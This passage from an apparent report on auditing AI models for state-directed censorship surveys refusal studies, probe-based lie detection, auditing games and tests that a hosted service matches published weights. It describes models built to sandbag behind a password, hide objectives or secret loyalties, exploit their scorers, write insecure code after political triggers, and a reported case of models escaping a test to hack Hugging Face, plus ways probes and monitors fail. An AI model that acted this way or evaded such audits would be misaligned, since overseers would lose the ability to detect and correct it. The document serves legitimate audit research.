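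Their other experiment is stronger because it compares each model with itself. They wrote requests for help with peaceful, lawful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. The versions were set in Beijing and Shanghai, in Washington and Atlanta, and in invented towns. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China. A general tendency to refuse political requests cannot explain this difference, since the requests were otherwise identical. The models were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the organising supported the government. This matches earlier research, which found that Chinese social media censors tolerate a good deal of complaint but suppress posts that could bring people together.

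### Models from Russia, the Gulf and the United States

In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models from China, Russia, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Israel, Europe and the United States to describe 3,991 political figures, in up to six languages. In a fresh conversation, the same model then rated how favourable its own description was on a five-point scale. The test resembles ordinary use because the researchers never asked a model for its opinions.

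The Gulf models Jais and Silma rated people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups relatively low, while Western models rated them relatively high. Chinese models rated critics of China especially low. The American models also differed significantly on progressive values, with Google's Gemini far toward the progressive end, so they do not provide a single baseline. Buyl and colleagues assume that no neutral position exists and report only differences between models. Their method can therefore show that Jais's ratings differ from Gemini's, but not that either model is censored. The data are from late 2024, and most of these models have since been replaced.

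Refusals at home also occur outside China. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, had very high refusal rates when users asked about political figures in Russian. In some apparent refusals, the model only said it had not heard of the person, so someone has to read the responses. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that both DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1, from the American company Meta, refused political content that had negligible malicious intent. It also found that the pattern of refusals did not depend on the country in question, which is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' result. The matched pairs used by Liu and colleagues isolate the effect of the country better than a collection of already controversial material does.

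### Insecure code after political words

Political training might also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested this by giving DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and varying one irrelevant detail, such as who the code was for or where the customer was based. It ran every task five times with each of 121 variants, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. It used the raw weights, so no filter on DeepSeek's service could affect the results.

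Without any trigger words, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time. When the prompt specified that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2 per cent, an increase of about eight percentage points. CrowdStrike describes the effect as an increase of "up to 50%", which is relative to the baseline. R1 also refused to write code for the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45 per cent of cases, while Western models almost always complied.

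The refusals are the more convincing result because the gap is so large, and the Tibet figure is less certain. The baseline and each variant had 250 replies (50 tasks run five times), which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 1 to 16 points for the Tibet difference. With 120 variants compared against the baseline, about six would look significant by chance, and CrowdStrike reports no correction for this. A language model judged the code, and it was right on about 91 per cent of the 85 replies that a person checked. If it was more likely to wrongly flag code that mentioned Tibet, that alone could produce part of the gap.

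CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately taught its model to sabotage anyone's code. It suggests "emergent misalignment", in which narrow training has broad side effects. A model that has learned to associate the word "Uyghurs" with something bad may behave badly when the word appears. Alternatively, the words may lower the code's quality for reasons unrelated to Beijing. Six of the eight places and groups in the test were sensitive in China, and the other two were the United States and the Islamic State. The test had no matched control, such as a persecuted religious group in another country, which would help to decide between these explanations.

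The company saw the same pattern, often more strongly, in a smaller model trained on R1's answers. Because of that training, the result offers some support but is not an independent replication. Remler and *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Central European think tank CEIAS, both cite the result without repeating the test. R1's weights are public, so another laboratory could rerun the test at modest cost.

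Effects like this worry Congress. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese models. In Finding 5, the committees state that the risks grow as the models become more capable, and that their behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". An ordinary coding test would indeed never mention Tibet. But the warning would be equally true of American models, and showing that a test could miss a problem is not evidence that the problem exists. The committees drew on company documents and public research, as well as classified briefings that outsiders cannot check.

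### Where a slanted answer comes from

*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that one of DeepSeek's models told researchers there was no evidence that Uyghur detention camps existed. An official might have ordered that answer, or the company's staff might have guessed what the regulator would punish and trained the model accordingly. The model might also have learned the answer from text in which the official version dominates, or a filter on the service might have replaced a franker reply. Users see the same answer in every case, but an audit for state direction has to distinguish these causes as far as it can.

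A filter is the easiest cause to identify. If the weights are public, an auditor can run the model outside the company's service and see whether the behaviour persists, as it did for CAISI and CrowdStrike. On a hosted service, the form of the reply can reveal a filter. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 on 646 sensitive topics through DeepSeek's API and sometimes received the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. GigaChat and YandexGPT returned canned refusals. Liu and colleagues counted such blocks together with the model's own refusals, and acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate the two. CAISI's scores, by contrast, leave out any censorship added by a filter, so users of a Chinese app may encounter more censorship than the scores suggest.

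A slant in a model's weights can carry over to models that other companies build from it, though the evidence is mixed. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official line. But researchers derived another model from the DeepSeek model in Albergotti's report, and its output included an acknowledgement that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

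The effect of training text is harder to isolate, but American models are a useful control because no Chinese regulator supervises them. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune* that a study in *Nature* found that Chinese state media gets into AI training data and can influence how models answer questions about China. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Some slant in Chinese-language answers can therefore arise without any order to the developer.

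Pan and Xu reasoned that if training text alone explained refusals, language should matter more than the developer's country. Every model refused more in Chinese, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger. CAISI, however, found a large language effect in Kimi K2 Thinking, whose agreement with official claims was nearly four times as high in Chinese as in English. The two studies measured different behaviors, and models plausibly pick up official claims largely from training text, while refusals come more from deliberate training.

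Evidence from inside the models indicates that some refusals don't come from gaps in the training text. In *Refusal Steering*, researchers adjusted the internal activity of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next to make it refuse less. It then gave a balanced answer when asked what young Chinese people think of their political system, so it already had the knowledge. CrowdStrike saw R1 write a detailed plan for a Falun Gong programming task in its reasoning and then refuse the task in a single sentence.

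The remaining explanations are the state's order and the company's self-censorship. Tests of answers cannot tell these apart, because both produce the same training and the same weights. Liu and colleagues point out that a company has good reason to censor more than its government asks, since it risks punishment for saying too much but not for saying too little. Timing helps slightly to separate them. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate in Pan and Xu's study, was based on a version from before China's generative AI rules took effect in August 2023. The three later Chinese models refused at least three times as often. But ChatGLM is only one model, and its university origins might also explain its openness. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish cause.

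Documents are better evidence of an instruction, and the regulator has published some. Pan and Xu quote the CAC's account of a campaign from April to July 2025. The CAC said that companies including 360 had improved their models' accuracy at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. This links state pressure to named firms, but it does not show which answers an official asked for, or whether anyone at the CAC has ever mentioned the war with Vietnam.

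### The tester's own politics

Governments that test foreign models have their own interest in the result. Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) reports on a memo showing that the US State and Commerce Departments were scoring Chinese models against Beijing's talking points. It also reports that an official said they might publish the results to raise awareness of the risks. When the DeepSeek evaluation appeared, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". This interest doesn't make CAISI's numbers wrong, but a list of one government's claims can only detect agreement with that government. The American models' low scores show that they seldom repeat Beijing's line, but the test does not measure whether they repeat Washington's.

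Grading can introduce the same difficulty. For *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025), researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high 1,200 questions and scored the answers for Chinese propaganda and "anti-U.S. sentiment". Unless the grading instructions are careful, accurate criticism of American policy could count as a fault. The study had no matching score for hostility to China. The main grader, GPT-4o, was also an OpenAI model, though human annotators took part too.

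Chinese academics have built tests with the opposite slant, which reward a model for identifying text that is unsafe under Chinese regulations. These tests are separate from the questions that China requires its developers to use, which are covered later. Remler reports that GPT-4o scored high on the academic tests and DeepSeek-R1 much higher. He attributes GPT-4o's score to bias in the training text and the design of the tests, and DeepSeek-R1's to deliberate alignment. He may be right, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm these explanations.

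A list of questions about China can also be too narrow to catch every state-aligned answer. Remler cites Estonia's foreign intelligence service, which found that DeepSeek-R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states. CEIAS describes research that found party slogans in R1's answers about culture and tourism.

An auditor can reduce these problems by taking talking points from several governments, marking each as true, false or disputed, and publishing the whole list. Matched questions also help. For example, the auditor could pair the question about 1979 with one about why the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, use the US government's stated reasons as the talking points, and grade both answers by the same rules.

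## Examining a model's weights and internal activity

An auditor who has a model's weights can run it without the developer's help, alter it, and record what happens inside it as it answers. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. It uses the final list to calculate the probability of each possible next token. Anyone with the weights can read these numbers, but working out what they mean is much harder.

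### What an auditor can do with the weights

The simplest use of the weights is to run the model on one's own machines, as CAISI and CrowdStrike did with DeepSeek's. The developer then cannot see the questions, limit their number, replace the model halfway through the audit or collect the user's data. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes a case from July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, an American AI company. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the attack code it had to send them. It then ran GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 logged events, which kept its sensitive data in-house. However, an audit of a downloaded copy doesn't cover the developer's app, which may run different weights.

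Having the weights also lets the auditor control the exact text that goes into the model. A chat app wraps each message in a fixed format that marks who is speaking. The auditor can leave out that format and have the model continue raw text, or write the first few words of the answer and let the model finish it. A model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings might still complete a sentence that begins "On the night of 3 June 1989, troops in Beijing".

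Auditors can also compare versions of a model. Tlaie and Farrell suggest measuring a model's fairness, robustness and compliance before and after fine-tuning to see what the extra training changed. Some developers, including DeepSeek with V3, also publish the "base" model, the version from before the stage that teaches it to chat and to refuse. Comparing it with the chat model could help auditors investigate state direction. If the base model readily describes an event and the chat model refuses to, the later training probably caused the refusal, rather than a shortage of text about the event. The comparison still wouldn't show whether an official asked for the refusal.

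The auditor can also fine-tune the model to bring out behaviour that earlier training suppressed, or read its activations directly, usually with a probe.

### How a probe is trained and scored

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations and predicts something about the model, such as whether its reply is a lie. To build one, the auditor needs replies whose status is already known. One way to get them is to ask the model true-or-false questions that it can answer correctly, and to tell it to deceive the user in some of the conversations. The auditor runs each conversation through the model, records the activations at a chosen layer and averages them over the reply, which gives one list of numbers, *h*₁ to *h*ₖ, for each reply. The simplest probe, a linear one, multiplies each number by a coefficient and adds up the results:

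score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*h*ₖ + *b*

Training adjusts the coefficients *w* and the constant *b* until lies tend to score high and honest replies low. The auditor then tests the probe on new questions, because it could do well on the training questions by memorising them.

The usual measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. As with automated graders, false alarms can still outnumber correct flags when lies are rare. A probe with an AUROC of 0.99 can catch roughly 95 per cent of lies while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of honest replies. If one reply in 100 is a lie, only about one flag in six will be correct.

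### How much access an auditor needs

Companies resist giving outsiders internal access, so it would be useful to know how much an auditor gains from it, and whether more questions or more computing power could replace it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this for three audit tasks. They varied three resources:

- **Access:** the model's output alone, then its raw scores or word probabilities, then its hidden layers one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output.
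- **Data:** the number of queries the auditor can make.
- **Compute:** the size of the auditor's probe, in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

They trained 64 probes for every combination of these resources, using a different random seed each time. Combinations that give the same audit quality form a curve, which shows how much of one resource can replace another.

| Task | What the probe has to work out | Models audited | Queries | Probe parameters |
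|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | The gap between the model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Manipulation | Whether the developer reported the model's real response or its response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Lies | Whether a reply is a lie | 4 open-weight language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 |

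For fairness, data and compute mattered more than deeper access. The researchers trained classifiers with a wide range of fairness gaps and scored each probe by its average error in estimating them. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small benefit from access makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs. The same reasoning should apply to an auditor who wants to know whether a model refuses more questions about one government than about another.

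Probes' ability to detect manipulation depended heavily on how much of the model they could access. In this task, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a similar input that falls into the opposite class. Probes that received only the final prediction did no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50, however many queries or parameters they had. On average, access to the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, plausibly because it retains information about the input that later layers lose. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little.

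These gains bring the average to only about 0.69 across all the data and compute budgets, so internal access was necessary but did not make detection reliable. The developer in this set-up also supplies the activations and could try to fake them. Goyal and colleagues argue that many layers of activations are harder to fake than one answer, but acknowledge that an auditor would need a good probe and many samples to catch a developer who tried. An auditor who has downloaded the weights avoids this problem by computing the activations independently.

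For lie detection, access to the hidden layer nearest the output was enough. It raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when the auditor had 3,000 conversations. The tests used about 5,000 conversations from each of four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, including Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and then gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right.

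More data helped, but did not fully make up for a lack of access. With 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers, the AUROC was 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 from 100 conversations and one hidden layer. With 3,000 conversations and one layer, it reached 0.98. The French model Mistral was an exception, since probes kept improving with access to its deeper layers and more data could replace that access. A rule that gives auditors just one layer could therefore be adequate for one company's model but not for another's.

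The study is a good argument against treating "white-box access" as something an auditor either has or lacks, but regulators should not write its numbers directly into rules. The classifiers in the first two tasks have only five inputs each, which makes them far simpler than a chatbot. The contour plots show the best of the 64 runs as measured on the test data, so the probes look somewhat better than an auditor could expect from a single run. None of the tasks involved political answers.

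### What auditing games have found

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another team tries to find it. Because the organisers know what the flaw is, they can measure how well the auditors did, which is rarely possible in a real audit.

The best-known auditing game is from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published in 2025. They trained a model to seek high marks from the automated scorers used in its training, even by exploiting the scorers' mistakes, and four teams looked for the objective without knowing what it was. Three teams had both the weights and the training data, and all three found it, so the result doesn't show how far they would have got with the weights alone. The fourth team could only query the model through an interface, and failed. One team's failure is weak evidence about what is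 possible through an interface, although people often cite the result as proof that auditors need the weights.

Later games have been less encouraging. AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic ran one on "sandbagging", in which a model hides how capable it is (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). The auditors received five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the activations. They identified one of the two sandbaggers but also accused all three harmless models, which the opposing team had given odd habits, such as using double negatives, to cause false alarms.

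In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

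The same ambiguity would affect an auditor looking for suppressed political knowledge. If the auditor fine-tunes a model on a frank account of the Tiananmen Square killings and the model then gives one, it may have learned the account from the auditor. A better test would be to fine-tune on one subject and ask about another. However, Taylor and colleagues found that training a model on tasks where it was not sandbagging did not bring out its ability on the tasks where it was. So if the model gives no details about the second subject, the auditor cannot conclude that it has none. The test is useful mainly when it succeeds. If a model trained to give frank answers about Tiananmen starts giving accurate details about Xinjiang that the auditor never supplied, it must have had them before the fine-tuning.

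Taylor and colleagues could not estimate how often each method works, because their whole exercise, including a practice round, involved only ten models and one team of auditors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is larger, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. One of the behaviours is a secret geopolitical loyalty, which is close to what people fear from a state-directed model. The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour.

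When the agent could only chat with the target in the ordinary way, at least one of its guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as raw text, raised the success rate to 58 per cent. Tools that read or alter the target's activations did worse than the best tool. Sparse autoencoders (which try to break activations down into recognisable concepts) and the logit lens (which translates the middle layers into words) helped little. Steering the target's activations towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

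The best tools were black-box ones, but this is consistent with the 2025 game, because using the best of them requires control over the raw text, which open weights always allow and most chat apps don't. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often underused its tools or could not tell a real signal from noise, so a stronger agent or a skilled person might get more out of the activations. The gains were large for models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but largely disappeared for those that had learned it from example conversations and had the strongest training against confessing.

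*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that black-box methods, which rely only on a model's interface, missed a secret loyalty unless the auditors knew whom it served. Even then, detection improved only modestly.

### What an inspection can miss

Probes detect the kind of lie they were trained on, but often little else. Goyal and colleagues tested their lie detectors on situations absent from the training data, such as a model denying that it knew an answer because the user had stated a harmful intention. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. The detectors for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance (0.49 and 0.47) when the models lied by choosing a different answer from the one they gave under neutral conditions.

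More training data usually made this slightly worse for probes that used hidden layers. The researchers suggest that these probes fitted one situation too closely. The probes may also have partly learned to detect the instruction to lie, which appeared in the training conversations but was often absent elsewhere. A model trained to give its government's version of events would have no such instruction in its prompt, so a clean result from one of these probes would be weak evidence that it was answering honestly.

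Lie detectors may also miss false state-aligned answers. If most of a model's training text gives the official version, the model may have no other version stored. A probe would then find no conflict between what the model has stored and what it writes, so an auditor would have to check the answers against the facts.

Backdoors are even harder to find. Tlaie and Farrell describe looking for them with gradients, which can sometimes point to a phrase with a suspiciously large effect on the output. But all such methods have a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved that a classifier can have a backdoor that nobody could feasibly find by querying it, even with a clean copy for comparison. They also proved that, for some simple types of model, even an inspector with all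 the weights and the training data could not feasibly tell the altered version from the clean one.

Both proofs assume, as much of internet security does, that certain problems in cryptography are too hard to solve in practice. The stronger result means that auditors should not expect a general-purpose scanner that can certify any model as free of backdoors, so inspection cannot meet a government's demand for such a certificate. The result does not cover large language models, and a careless backdoor may well be found. It is also not evidence that anyone has put a backdoor in a public model.

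### Open and closed weights

Anyone in any country can inspect an open-weight model without asking its developer or its developer's government. A university in Jakarta can fine-tune DeepSeek-R1 and publish what it finds, and a laboratory in Beijing can repeat the work. Neither can do this with the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic, because those companies keep the weights private. As a result, outsiders can look further inside many Chinese models than inside the best American ones, even though Chinese law gives the state more power over developers. But inspecting a model's weights doesn't reveal what a company's staff have been told or where its app sends users' chats.

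For closed models, the auditor has to work on the developer's terms. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes seven categories of risk that developers fear, including theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities from what the evaluator sees, stolen passwords, and access that continues after the job is over. The report rates these risks for six types of access, from simple queries up to the model's internals and training data, and matches them with safeguards, such as giving evaluators only the access they need and only for a limited time.

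Hurel and colleagues drew on workshops with evaluators and AI companies. Google, which has its own closed models to protect, supported the project. Their report does not cover inspections by governments, which are the hardest case here because the report lists state-sponsored theft among the dangers, and a company asked to open its model to another country's official inspectors would have to consider whether they might also be spies.

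One solution is a secure room on the developer's premises, where auditors can examine the model but take nothing away. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but said it was not yet feasible. Something similar has since happened on a small scale. After the attack on Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how the company's models had behaved. Even on site, their access was restricted. According to Goyal and colleagues, they were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

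The alternative is supervised remote access. Tlaie and Farrell call access "de facto white-box" when the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights. For example, the auditor might send a probe to the developer's server and receive only the scores. Isolated hardware can protect the weights from the auditor, and contracts can add penalties for misuse. This could give an auditor most of the technical benefits of having the weights, but the auditor has to trust that the server holds the right model and returns the real results. An auditor with a downloaded copy can check both. The developer, or the government behind it, can also end remote access.

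### Possible Chinese limits on releasing weights

Auditors' access to Chinese weights also depends on Beijing, which could stop companies from publishing them. In July 2026, The Next Web's *China weighs export controls on its own AI models and chips* described reports by the *Financial Times* and Reuters that the government was considering limits. The commerce ministry had reportedly talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about a tiered review that might keep the most advanced systems, open or closed, inside China. In a speech that month, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concluded in August that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness and control.

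On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries jointly issued a draft, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), that proposes adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports. The public could comment until 15 November, and no final version had appeared by early December. In the meantime, exporters must register before transferring the listed technologies abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that one stated aim is to prevent misuse, for example of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own.

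The draft is milder than the July reports suggested. It exempts technology that is already public, which should cover weights that companies have released. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said in published answers to reporters that open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, with approval granted more or less on application. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, but offering it through an app or programming interface would not. Black-box audits could therefore continue much as before, though a developer would probably need a licence to give a foreign auditor a private copy of a restricted model.

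Some details come only from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reports that the account said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them overseas. The account also gave thresholds for large models: more than 10^26 operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability in the global top ten. Models trained on "important data" would face restrictions whatever their size, and the rules would ban the export of any model trained on "core data", which China regards as most sensitive. Foreign auditors might particularly want to inspect a model trained on core data, but they would have no lawful way to get its weights.

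For now, the evidence is against an imminent shutdown. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, argues that Beijing is letting models flow out while making clear that it could stop them. That seems right. Even if the ministry always grants the licence, needing permission to publish weights gives a developer another reason to keep the government happy, including in what its models say.

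The United States could also make this work harder. Uren reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions on Chinese AI companies were "on the table", after another official accused Moonshot of copying American models' abilities on a large scale. Depending on their terms, sanctions could make it legally risky for American researchers to work with a listed company's models, even if China still allowed the company to release them.

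If Chinese developers stopped releasing new weights, auditors could still question the hosted services, but they could no longer tell whether a slant came from the model or from a filter on the app. They also couldn't compare a base model with its chat version, fine-tune the model to look for suppressed knowledge, or repeat a test like CrowdStrike's on the raw weights. Research could continue on R1 and other models that people have already downloaded, because nobody can recall those copies, but it would become less relevant each year to the models people were using.

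## Checking that the running service is the model that was audited

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 tested the weights, not the service most people use. The agency downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it controlled. It did not query Z.ai's interface or any other company's, and warned that tests of those interfaces might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

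The agency had to infer which version to test. It chose one that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because a public listing suggested that Z.ai serves this version to its users. It added no filters, because a company that hosts the model itself would start without any. The results therefore describe what such a company would get.

### What can differ

Several things can separate a service from the weights behind it:

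- The provider can add or change a system prompt. Altered system prompts reached users of the Grok chatbot on X three times in 2025, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) recount in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Its maker, xAI, blamed rogue employees twice and a bad update once.
- Filters can block questions or change replies.
- The provider can compress the weights to save money (quantisation), which slightly changes the model's behaviour.
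- It can route some requests to another model. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) notes that gateways, which sell access to many companies' models, typically don't disclose their routing and may cut long prompts short. Some Chinese services have allegedly passed users' prompts to Claude.
- It can update the model without telling anyone.

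Most of these changes have innocent uses. But a provider ordered to alter its model's answers would probably start with the system prompt or a filter, because neither requires retraining.

### Comparing the service with a reference copy

If the weights are public, the auditor can send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy, then test whether the two sets of replies could have come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, score the similarity of two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. Their test statistic (a form of "maximum mean discrepancy") is then:

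*D* = average similarity within the reference replies + average similarity within the service's replies − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

If both sets of replies come from the same model, replies are as similar across the sets as within them, and *D* is close to zero.

In an invented example, the auditor asks for a three-word description of Taiwan, three times from each side, and counts matching words.

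| | First reply | Second reply | Third reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference copy | a self-governing island | a self-governing democracy | a self-governing island |
| Service | part of China | part of China | a self-governing island |

The three pairs of reference replies share 2, 3 and 2 words, an average of 2.33. The service's pairs share 3, 0 and 0, an average of 1. The nine pairs with one reply from each set share 8 words in all, an average of 0.89. So *D* = 2.33 + 1 − 2 × 0.89 ≈ 1.56.

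To judge whether 1.56 is large, the auditor shuffles the six replies into two groups of three and recalculates *D*. Four of the ten possible groupings give a value of at least 1.56, so chance would produce such a result 40 per cent of the time, and it does not show that the running service differs from the audited model. With 30 replies from each side in the same proportions, far fewer than one shuffle in a thousand would give a value as high as the original grouping does.

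In simulations, Gao and colleagues detected compressed or watermarked models in a median of 77.4 per cent of trials, using about ten replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts. They then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

A difference does not imply deceit. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that the same statistic flagged one service in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each reply. When they restored the space, the statistic flagged it in 21 per cent of trials.

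Zhu and colleagues' own test is harder for a provider to recognise because it sends each prompt once and takes the prompts from ordinary conversations. For each prompt, the auditor generates 100 replies from the reference copy, scores them and the service's single reply by how highly the reference model ranks their words, and notes where the service's reply falls in the order. If the models are the same, the service's reply is equally likely to fall at any position. The test reliably detected hidden system prompts that told a model to drop its safety rules, but mostly missed 8-bit compression.

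Those system prompts affected nearly every reply. The test would probably miss an instruction that applied to only one subject, unless the auditor added prompts about that subject, as in the tests of political answers described earlier.

Honest providers also choose different temperature settings, penalties for repeated words and default system prompts, which makes a substituted model harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the two older tests to tolerate such differences, and neither could then detect a provider that sent 10 per cent of 200 requests to a cheaper model.

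The replacement test measures how improbable each reply is under the claimed model, compared with what that model would typically write. It then finds the one temperature setting at which these scores average zero. This accounts for most of the provider's legitimate choices, because a provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together. The test then counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations too improbable, since a substitute model produces individual replies that stay improbable at any temperature.

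The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent on 26 apparently honest services. In 13 of 16 set-ups, it detected a substitute model that produced 10 per cent of replies at least 69 per cent of the time, for less than 16 US cents in fees. It also flagged a service that openly adds its own system prompt in 79 to 99 per cent of audits. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, served from the developer's own platform, the test detected it at most 7 per cent of the time on long replies, even when the substitute produced a quarter of them. This is a serious gap because a developer could more plausibly serve a slightly different version of its own model than a rival's model.

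### Watching for silent changes

In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's replies for weeks before anyone identified them, even though at the peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to one model. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use the case to argue for constant monitoring. They look for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change to the model alters how often each one appears. An auditor can repeat these prompts cheaply and needs only the service's text output.

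The 2025 study by Chauvin and colleagues used word probabilities instead, though only 23 per cent of the services they could reach on the gateway OpenRouter returned them. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 services and compared the probabilities of the first token with those from the day before. They recorded 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability. The two providers that replied to their questions declined to give details. The study found no change in DeepSeek's own service, but it had only about a month of data on it, which is weak evidence that the model stayed the same.

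This kind of monitoring compares a service's current replies with its earlier ones, so it also works on closed models. It cannot show what changed or why, and a provider that recognises the monitoring prompts could keep its replies to them constant. Auditors can best use it to decide when to repeat the full test. It also doesn't show that the service matched the audited model in the first place. To check this for a closed model, an auditor working on the developer's premises could record a set of replies from the audited version, and outsiders could later compare the live service's replies with them.

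### Fingerprints and published scores

Auditors sometimes need to find out where a model came from. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that a company can download a model, adapt and rename it, and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. An equality test can't trace such a model, because an adapted model is expected to differ from the original. The auditor instead needs a fingerprint, a pattern of behaviour that survives adaptation but is rare in unrelated models.

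Shared mistakes can indicate that two models are related. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests a suspect model with multiple-choice questions to which the original model gives the same wrong answer, whatever the order of the options, and which an unrelated model answers differently. In one demonstration with 40 such questions, a model derived from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as the original 39 times. An unrelated model did so 10 times, as expected from guessing among four options. Across 770 pairs of models, the method identified 87.8 per cent of the related pairs and wrongly linked 1 per cent of the unrelated ones. It assumes that the provider has not altered the model or its interface to evade the test.

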